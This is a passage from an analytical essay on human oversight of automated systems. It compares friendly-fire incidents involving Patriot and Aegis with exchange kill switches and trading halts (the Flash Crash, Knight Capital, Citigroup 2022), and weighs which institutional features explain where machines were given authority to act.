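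The launchers' standby setting resembles the firing key on an Aegis ship. Taking the launchers off standby works as approval only if the person doing it knows that a launch may come next. In April 2003, the officer apparently thought of it as preparation.

### Why the Patriot crews' supervision was nominal

Hawley, the army's engineering psychologist, traced the Patriot shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Engineers had automated one function after another without working out what job this left for the crew or how people could do it well. He called this "undisciplined automation". The army then taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Tests had shown years earlier that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the army neither fully corrected the problem nor prepared operators to handle it.

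In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that the training relied too heavily on fixed drills. A drill teaches a crew which buttons to press when the screen shows a missile, but not to check whether the object's speed, height and route make sense for a missile, or to remember that friendly aircraft are returning to a nearby base. Experienced operators also tended to move on to other jobs, leaving junior soldiers at the consoles. The crew could stop an engagement but had little basis for deciding when to stop one.

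Patriot's designers had prepared for large Soviet attacks, in which many tracks would be hostile. Iraq was very different. According to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile:

41,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 4,600

If the software detected every missile but also mistook one friendly sortie in 4,600 for a missile, half of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. A crew taught to expect real attacks would see no difference between those aircraft and the real missiles.

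Crews had some reason to trust Patriot, which the board considered a substantial success against ballistic missiles. But the board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it, and better IFF and communications. The army added advanced training for selected operators, but in 2017 Hawley still considered the overall change inadequate. Requiring crews to approve each shot is easy, but training them to judge those shots well takes years.

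### *Gettysburg* in 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than expected. The first jet's two crew members saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit the aircraft. The second jet accelerated, and a missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

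Some of the fault lay with the equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that during the deployment the ship's IFF had failed intermittently and Link 16, the data link that shared aircraft positions, had broken down repeatedly. Because a helicopter was landing, the crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. A navy officer said the IFF fault affected other ships too. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

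The crew also made mistakes. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they labelled the two jets "unknown", wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working. That last assumption made the lack of a friendly reply seem much stronger evidence of an enemy than it was. To use invented figures, suppose enemies never answer an IFF challenge and friendly aircraft fail to answer 2 percent of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is an enemy by 50. If friendly aircraft fail to answer half the time, silence only doubles those odds. The crew therefore needed to know that their IFF was unreliable to judge what the silence meant.

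Commanders had also given *Gettysburg* little chance to practise with the carrier, even though the ship was in charge of the group's air defence. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and did not take part in planning that night's attack. The plan for the carrier's aircraft did not reach every unit, and officers changed it after the Houthis responded. The captain was surprised to learn that strike aircraft were now helping with air defence and telephoned his superiors to object.

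The group's staff noticed the danger when their military lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two shots came within about a minute of each other, but the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

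Investigators blamed the captain most heavily and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The navy removed many passages from the published report, including the disciplinary measures, so outsiders cannot fully judge how the navy divided the blame.

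### When to trust the machine

Operators do better to ask where a particular piece of information comes from than to follow a general rule about whom or what to trust. An instruction to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but the army had taught the Patriot crews something close to that. An instruction to trust experienced colleagues would have made matters worse on *Vincennes*. The airliner's altitude was measured directly, and two separate sources agreed on it. The label "anti-radiation missile" was inferred by software that compared a flight path with a list of criteria. The crews could conclude very little from the missing IFF replies unless they knew that both ends of the system worked.

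Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that systems with fixed rules often do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Patriot's classification rules may have been reasonable for the war its designers expected, but the Tornado's crew died because the battery applied those rules in a different war.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, while the blamed operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in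 2009, after which public accounts concentrated on human error and paid less attention to how the systems had confused their operators.

The Patriot crews were in the position Elish describes. They formally made the final decision, but designers had chosen the criteria, the army had taught the crews to accept the result, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications. If the crews had taken all the blame, the army would have had less reason to change any of this.

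The idea fits *Vincennes* badly, because officials defended both the ship's crew and Aegis and placed much of the blame on Iran. The investigators found no negligence in the navy and recommended no punishment. Crist gave the air warfare officer a letter of censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he told reporters that Rogers had never received the clear evidence he needed to rule out an attack.

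*Gettysburg* falls somewhere in between. The captain took most of the blame for a decision made with faulty equipment and a poorly integrated team. But he had real control over the shot, and investigators believed he could have understood the problems and reduced the risk. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Elish's idea is a useful warning against stopping an investigation at the operator, but an operator with bad equipment can still be responsible.

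### What meaningful control would have required

"Meaningful human control" became a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons after Article 36, a British campaign group, promoted the phrase in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said it required predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability. In practice, a person deciding whether to fire needs enough time to assess the target, sources of evidence that don't share the same possible error, and the authority to wait.

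Rogers first learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gun battle took up much of his attention. He could have had more time by keeping the ship further from the gunboats. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which weakens the claim that events alone forced the captain to hurry. The independent evidence was already available from the altitude readout and aboard *Sides*. A rule could have required someone to check any report of a descent against the readout, which would have taken only seconds. Rogers had the authority to wait and had already used it at 20 miles. But waiting looked dangerous to any captain who remembered the frigate *Stark*, on which an Iraqi jet's missiles had killed 37 sailors the year before.

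The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a working link to people who could see the wider air traffic, and a classification rule suited to Iraqi weapons. They had only a minute, so they also needed orders on when they could accept the risk of waiting. Switching off the radar can sometimes defeat an anti-radiation missile, because it removes the signal the missile follows, but it also leaves nearby troops without protection. The officer in the F/A-18 case needed a way to prepare the launchers that could not itself start an engagement.

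On *Gettysburg*, the investigators thought that there had been enough time. Most of the missing evidence was on other ships and aircraft, including the carrier, whose crew knew that it still had jets to recover. The captain needed a current list of the aircraft still in the air, a clear warning that his IFF was unreliable, and people who would challenge him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late for it to help.

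## Trading halts and kill switches on exchanges

Computers match buyers with sellers on stock exchanges and place most of the orders. By 2012, high-frequency traders, whose computers may buy and sell within a fraction of a second, accounted for more than 60 percent of share trading in America and about 40 percent in Europe (Flanagan, 2012, *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*). Nobody approves these orders one at a time, but people can still stop trading, and they have set limits at which computers stop it automatically.

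Stopping a market is much safer than stopping a ship's defences during an attack, but it can still do harm. Investors who need to sell cannot, and a trading firm that loses its connection still owns whatever it has bought, the price of which may keep changing.

### The layers an order passes through

An order on an American exchange can meet five kinds of control:

| Control | What triggers it | How fast it works |
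|---|---|---|
| Broker's pre-trade limits | An order that is too large, badly priced or beyond the firm's financial limits | Before the order leaves the broker, usually within a thousandth of a second |
| Price bands | An order that would trade too far from recent prices | Immediately, with a five-minute pause if prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds |
| Kill switch | A person at the broker or exchange, or a preset limit | Almost immediately once triggered, but a person may take minutes to decide |
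| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent in the S&P 500 share index since the previous close | Automatically, once the index reaches the level |
| Cancellation of trades | Exchange staff, usually after a complaint | Minutes or hours after the trade |

The first layer comes from Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

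Price bands move with a share's average price over the past five minutes. For a large company, the band is normally 5 percent either side, so if its shares have averaged $100, exchanges will not let them trade below $95 or above $105. The bands are wider for smaller companies.

A kill switch cancels one trader's open orders and blocks new ones, while a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 or 13 percent, unless it is nearly closing time. If the market falls 20 percent, they stop trading for the rest of the day.

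Cancelling trades is the last resort because it hurts people who did nothing wrong. Someone who bought shares in an erroneous sale and resold them may still owe shares to the second buyer after the first trade is cancelled. Exchanges therefore cancel trades only when the price differed from the market price by at least a percentage they published in advance.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Several of these controls did not exist on May 6, 2010. At 2:32 p.m. New York time that day, with share prices already falling, an asset manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 and trade on CME, an exchange group in Chicago. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's algorithm set its sales each minute at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it ended up selling.

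Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but that afternoon it was misleading because fast traders were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. If volume rose from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would raise its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if nobody new wanted to keep the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45 fundamental sellers, who were trading to change their longer-term holdings, had sold about 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000.

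At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in half a second. The last 6 points took five milliseconds, as the fall set off stop orders, which sell automatically at a chosen price level. CME's software detected the cascade and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange matched none of them. The price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME's chief executive in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010).

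No person could have ordered that pause in time. People had decided beforehand what kind of price movement should cause one.

CME had an interest in praising its own software, but the SEC and the futures regulator also concluded in their official investigation that the pause had helped. The pause gave traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset, according to the passage quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). The recovery began before the asset manager's algorithm stopped selling at 2:51, so the end of that selling did not cause it. The pause's role is still somewhat uncertain, because SPY, a fund that follows the same index, turned upwards at about the same moment without a pause of its own. But SPY's price tends to follow the futures, so the pause may have helped it too.

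Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to them and the price reached its low 83 seconds later. A pause works poorly when traders can take the same order to an exchange that is still open. Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures had turned. The buyers at such prices were market makers, firms that had to offer to buy and sell at all times and met this duty with token offers they never expected anyone to accept.

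The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The fall was just short of 10 percent and did not trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, because the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent. Nasdaq later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from the market, but sales at half price stood, and the sellers bore the loss.

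The official investigation of the crash found that an algorithm had done what its user instructed. Testing the software for faults would not have prevented that. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* instead attributes the crash to an error in high-frequency trading software.

In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 percent in five minutes, and all exchanges had to observe them. Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. Regulators also lowered the market-wide triggers to their present levels. An advisory committee thought CME's pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME still relies on pauses that typically last two to ten seconds, according to Topstep Brokerage's guide *CME Velocity Logic*.

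### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to Power Peg, an old function in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and they did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

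In July 2012 Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician had to copy the software to eight servers but missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after filling the customer's order.

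Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that held unexplained trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it was trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to start Power Peg as well.

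Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then 212 customer orders had resulted in 4 million trades. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold a net $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Circuit breakers gave little protection because most prices moved too little to trigger them. The moves were also too small for Knight to undo most of the trades. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the SEC refused to reverse the rest (WatersTechnology, *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*). Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. By then Knight had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

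### What an earlier stop would have saved

Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute:

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million

| Orders stopped after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |

The real loss probably grew faster after the failed repair, in which case an early stop would have saved even more. Either way, a person could have prevented most of the damage. Ten minutes is a long time by an air traffic controller's standards, but Knight's staff had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate later. They may also have hesitated because disconnecting would have interrupted real customers' orders.

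An automatic limit would have been far quicker. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the suspicious account's $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in less than a second if it had been able to block orders.

### The argument at the SEC's roundtable

On 2 October 2012 the SEC brought together exchanges, brokers and technology specialists to discuss such failures. They agreed that markets needed kill switches but disagreed on how to design them, according to a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, titled *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*.

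Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, wanted kill switches to trigger automatically. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, he argued that people cannot keep track of such complex systems, so the markets needed "computers monitoring computers". Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, wanted an exchange that noticed strange trading to have a "human discussion" with the firm before shutting it off. In BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012), he warned that automatically shutting off his firm would destabilise the market. He also considered automatic switches more dangerous than manual ones, because they are software and can malfunction too.

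Steinberg's concern applies most strongly to firms like his own, TD Ameritrade, which served ordinary investors. If an exchange cut it off while prices were falling sharply, many of those investors could be unable to sell. A quick stop is easier to justify when a firm trades mainly with its own money. But Knight did both kinds of business, so a rule based on the type of firm would not have settled whether to cut it off quickly.

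The comparison of late and wrong actions used for other alarms gives a rough idea of what a conversation costs. Suppose a telephone call takes five minutes, a real failure loses money at Knight's rate, and wrongly shutting off a broker does $5 million of harm. If p is the share of alarms that are real, an immediate shutdown does less harm when

p × 51 > (1 − p) × 5

or when more than about 9 percent of the alarms are real. The $5 million is invented, and a wrong shutdown on a panicky day might cost many times more. It is also hard to know p in advance, since an exchange cannot easily tell a runaway algorithm from a firm with a lot of customers.

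Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better than kill switches that adjusted to conditions. Panellists accepted that simplicity mattered but wanted several thresholds, and time to explain themselves before a switch operated. Schapiro rejected a suggestion that stopping orders was a commercial decision for each firm, because a failure at one firm could damage confidence in the whole market.

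Four days earlier, the Industry Working Group (2012), made up of exchanges and large trading firms, had proposed a compromise in which each exchange would add up the positions a broker had built since the morning. The exchange would send automatic alerts as the total approached an agreed limit. The firm could then explain the trading and raise the limit if appropriate. If the firm did nothing, the exchange would stop its trading when the total reached the limit, and trading could resume only after an authorised person at the firm had spoken to the exchange.

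The working group wanted to count purchases in one stock and sales in another as separate risks and add them together, which puts Knight's position at $6.65 billion. Subtracting the firm's sales from its purchases would have shown a position of only $350 million.

With a limit of $1 billion and an alert at half that, Knight would have received the alert after a little over three minutes, and the shutdown would have followed about three minutes later. That leaves time for a short conversation, but the shutdown would happen even if nobody answered the telephone. But each exchange would have seen only its own share of Knight's trading, so the actual shutdown might have come much later unless the exchanges pooled their figures or set lower limits.

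Jamil Nazrali of the trading firm Citadel suggested that firms have a separate connection through which a trader could quickly cancel open orders. If the ordinary trading system fails, a kill switch inside it may fail too.

### What the rules came to require

By December 2012 two American exchange groups, BATS and Direct Edge, had installed automatic and manual kill switches. Critics quoted by Flanagan expected firms to set the limits so high that the switches would never operate. Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds to CFTC Concept Release* reports that switches were also common in futures trading, where every broker that answered an industry survey used some means of stopping orders.

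After Knight, US Rule 15c3-5 still required brokers to block orders beyond their limits, but it did not prescribe a particular kill switch. The US futures regulator proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015, dropped them in 2020, and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

The European Union went further. Its markets regulator's guidelines on automated trading took effect in May 2012, and binding rules known as MiFID II followed in January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and staff must watch trading in real time. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU.

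Australia's regulator announced new rules in late 2012 and brought them into force in 2014. The rules required brokers to have direct control over the filters that screened automated orders and to be able to suspend an automated system immediately.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The business had hard limits, warnings, a final confirmation and two monitoring teams at the time.

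The trader looked at the field meant to show the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The trader did not scroll down before overriding every warning that could be overridden. A last window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

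The hard limits, which the trader could not override, worked better and blocked $248 billion of the order. They would have blocked all of it if the London desk had adopted a limit on the total value of an order that Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. Instead, $189 billion reached an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, and further automatic controls suspended most of that.

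Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, and one broad European index fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07, found the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The bank lost $48 million, and its regulators fined it almost £62 million.

This is strong evidence against relying on warnings. The trader had the authority to stop the order and more than one chance to do so, but the software made overriding the warnings as easy as cancelling. The two monitoring teams did no better. One, covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

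Yet the trader did end the incident, and had time to do so because the algorithm sold slowly. In almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. If it had been built to sell everything at once, the trader would have had nothing left to cancel. Slower execution gives a supervisor more time to intervene, but it also exposes a firm with a genuine order to price changes while it waits.

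### Do halts calm markets?

A halt can help if potential buyers need time to notice a low price, find money or check the news. It can also do harm. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear being locked in may sell early, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared trading halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange with similar price movements that did not lead to a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. This counts against the claim that halts calm trading. However, the exchange may have halted the shares with the most dramatic news, and comparing similar price movements cannot fully correct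 for that.

China's market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, failed within four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on two of those four days. On the second, 7 January, the session lasted less than half an hour, including the halt, and regulators suspended the breaker that night. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately, before the market closed.

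American exchanges set their triggers further apart, and their circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market never reached the second level. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 still closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so the halts did not reverse the falls. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the group's members had helped to design the system, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without it.

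More recent theory is less favourable to trading halts. In a model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), a market-wide circuit breaker lowers prices, raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. The model covers investors who trade to share risk and leaves out typing errors and runaway software, which are among the better reasons for halting trading.

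The evidence is better for short pauses that stop a mechanical cascade than for long halts that interrupt a general fall. Few traders have any reason to rush to sell before a five-second pause, but they have much more reason to do so before a halt that could prevent them from selling for the rest of the day.

### AI-driven trading

Regulators have mostly applied these older rules to AI. MiFID II covers any computer algorithm that decides the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement, so it covers those based on machine learning. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but does not list trading. Staff at the US futures regulator advised in December 2024 that existing obligations apply to firms that use AI, and Britain's FCA has said it does not plan separate AI rules.

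India's rules for algorithmic trading by retail investors are more specific, and became compulsory for all brokers in April 2026. Each algorithmic order must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, so that the exchange can shut off one algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers. Firms that sell algorithms whose logic users cannot see must register with the regulator and keep a research report on each algorithm.

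The older controls carry over fairly well to AI trading because they apply to orders, positions and prices. A limit of $1 billion works the same way whether a person, a simple program or a neural network exceeds it, which helps explain why some people see market halts as a model for controlling AI in general. Testing carries over less well because a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when the firm tested it.

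Limits on individual firms also can't catch a problem that many firms share. If 50 firms use similar AI models and all sell on the same signal, each may stay within its own limits while the market collapses. Only price bands and market-wide circuit breakers would then respond. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators review how exchanges set these controls, because AI could make large price movements faster.

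## Which institutional features explain the outcomes

Exchanges let computers match every order, and airline pilots must follow a collision-avoidance device even when a controller gives a conflicting instruction. Yet a person decides whether to launch American nuclear missiles, which of two converging airliners should turn and, most of the time, whether an Aegis ship fires. These fields differ in many ways, any of which might explain why people make some of these decisions and machines make others.

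The table compares eight cases. In most of them, machines gained at least some authority. This matters because a feature cannot explain why some fields refused to automate if the fields that did automate have it too. A rival operator is any organisation, including an enemy, that gains when the operator being described is slow.

| Case | Time budget | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a late action | Safe state | Named responsible person | Rival operators | Organised profession | Independent accident investigator | Outcome |
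|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear launch | 20 minutes or less | Nuclear war by mistake | Silo missiles lost, submarines survive | Holding fire, if enough weapons survive | President | One main enemy | No | No | President must order a launch |
| Separating airliners | A few minutes | Collision | Collision | None in the air | Controller on duty | None | Yes, except for some years after 1981 | Yes | AERA cancelled, controller decides |
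| Collision avoidance | About 35 seconds | Usually a needless climb or descent | Collision | None in the air | Airline captain | Many airlines under one rule | Yes | Yes | Machine outranks controller |
| Train braking | Seconds to about two minutes | Usually a short delay | Collision | Stopped train | Driver | Other railways, mostly on their own tracks | Yes | At first the regulator, later a separate board | Machine brakes, though drivers could long prevent it |
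| Driverless metros | Seconds to minutes | Injury if a train moves, delay if it stops | Collision | Stopped train | No driver, so the operating company | Usually none | Yes, in many cities | In most countries | Machine drives |
| Aegis | 17 to 68 seconds | Airliner or friendly aircraft shot down | Ship hit | None under attack | Captain | Enemy forces | No | No, the navy investigates | Machine can fire, but captains usually leave this off |
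| Patriot in 2003 | About a minute | Friendly aircraft shot down | Battery or troops hit | None under attack | Crew on duty, formally | Enemy forces | No | No, the armed forces investigate | Machine could fire until commanders restricted it |
| Matching orders on exchanges | Less than a second | Financial loss, sometimes reversible | Lost business or a worse price | Trading halt, with some harm | Nobody for each order | Many exchanges and firms | Weak | No, regulators investigate | Machine acts within preset limits |

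The Aegis times come from the earlier worked example with one missile just below the speed of sound and another at Mach 3. Several other entries are rough judgments about long and varied histories.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm is the obvious reason to keep a person in charge, and nuclear launch policy offers a near-experimental test of its effect. Under President Reagan's 1981 directive, commanders could launch bombers on warning more readily than missiles, although the sensors, officials and enemy were the same. The main difference was that bombers could turn back. Railways made a similar distinction, letting machines stop trains decades before letting them start trains.

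Irreversible harm explains little about human control unless one also compares the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late one, and how often each would happen. A mid-air collision is irreversible, and a wrong advisory from a collision avoidance device can cause one, but regulators gave the device priority because a late response is much more likely to kill people than an unnecessary climb.

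That comparison explains the outcomes better. It supports automatic control in collision avoidance and train braking, but human control in nuclear launch as long as the submarines survive, because a president who waits loses some missiles but can still retaliate. On a warship, firing by mistake and failing to fire can both kill people, which is consistent with the navy's practice of keeping automatic fire for mass raids and leaving it off when most of the traffic is harmless.

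### Someone to answer for the decision

An Aegis captain approves the firing rules and takes the blame if they go wrong, so has a strong reason to be careful with them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a similar effect among regulators. They get blamed if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well and no blame for refusing something good. Korzekwa works at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, and thinks this is one reason regulators can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars.

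The captain's position is more balanced than the regulator's, because a captain who waits too long may lose the ship. Responsibility for both acting wrongly and waiting too long encourages care, but it doesn't always favour keeping the machine switched off.

Responsibility also tends to follow control, so it does little to explain who gets control in the first place. If officials can reassign responsibility when a machine takes over, the existing assignment can't be much of an obstacle to automation. An airline captain is legally responsible for the aircraft but must still follow a collision-avoidance advisory. When ICAO gave these advisories priority, it relieved controllers of responsibility for separating the aircraft until the manoeuvre was over. On a driverless metro, the company is responsible for the train because there is no driver.

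Making a named person responsible may still improve human control where it already exists, because that person has a reason to insist on a working switch and on training in how to use it. But they also need the means to judge when to use it. Patriot crews were formally responsible for their shots but had little basis for refusing one.

### Operators with no rival to outrun

The FAA could automate slowly because it had no competitor. When its AERA automation program ended in 1994, airlines had no faster air traffic service to switch to. LIFFE, London's futures exchange, did have a competitor. Its floor traders were powerful enough to delay automation there, and in early 1997 they still handled most of the trading in futures on German government bonds face to face. But they couldn't stop that trading from moving to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, which had taken nearly all of it within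 two years. LIFFE closed its floor soon afterward.

The lack of a rival does not explain human control. Most metros have a single operator and so face no rival, yet they have automated further than any other passenger railway. The United States left the nuclear launch decision with the president even though it faced a rival with thousands of missiles.

A monopoly can also create its own pressure to hurry. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) asks why American air traffic control has stayed safe while NASA lost two space shuttles. Neither government agency had a domestic competitor, and both were short of money. But NASA had won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would fly often enough to pay for itself. Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals in the booster rockets after several flights, and each time they judged the risk acceptable. The night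 before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Four of the company's managers reversed that advice, the seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Rivalry seems to matter most when a slow operator loses business immediately and no authority can bind all the competitors. When an authority can bind them all, rivals often accept limits together. American airlines all had to install TCAS, and American brokers all have to block orders that exceed their limits, so none of them gains an advantage by omitting these safeguards.

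### Time, and Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why some systems leave their operators so little time. In *Normal Accidents*, he sorts systems by two properties. In a complex system, small failures can combine in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision a week later.

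Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four things went wrong there, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have such accidents however hard people try. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even though they are rare. Military early warning is one of his examples.

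If Perrow is right, the best way to keep a person useful is to loosen the coupling. He writes that separation rules and narrow routes did this for air traffic control. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make the point more strongly in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the contacts between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Missile submarines do much the same for a president, because they remove the need to retaliate within minutes of a warning.

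But extra slack may also make automation easier, as the fences and platform doors that keep tracks clear did on metro lines. So the time available can't by itself explain why a decision stayed with people.

A lack of time is a better predictor of the outcomes. In the four cases that allow about a minute or less (collision avoidance, order matching, Aegis and Patriot), designers let the machine act by itself or gave its orders priority over a person's. Aegis captains who insist on approving every shot accept that they may fire too late against the fastest missiles. Where operators had several minutes, as in nuclear launch and air traffic control, people kept the decision, though the driverless metros are an exception.

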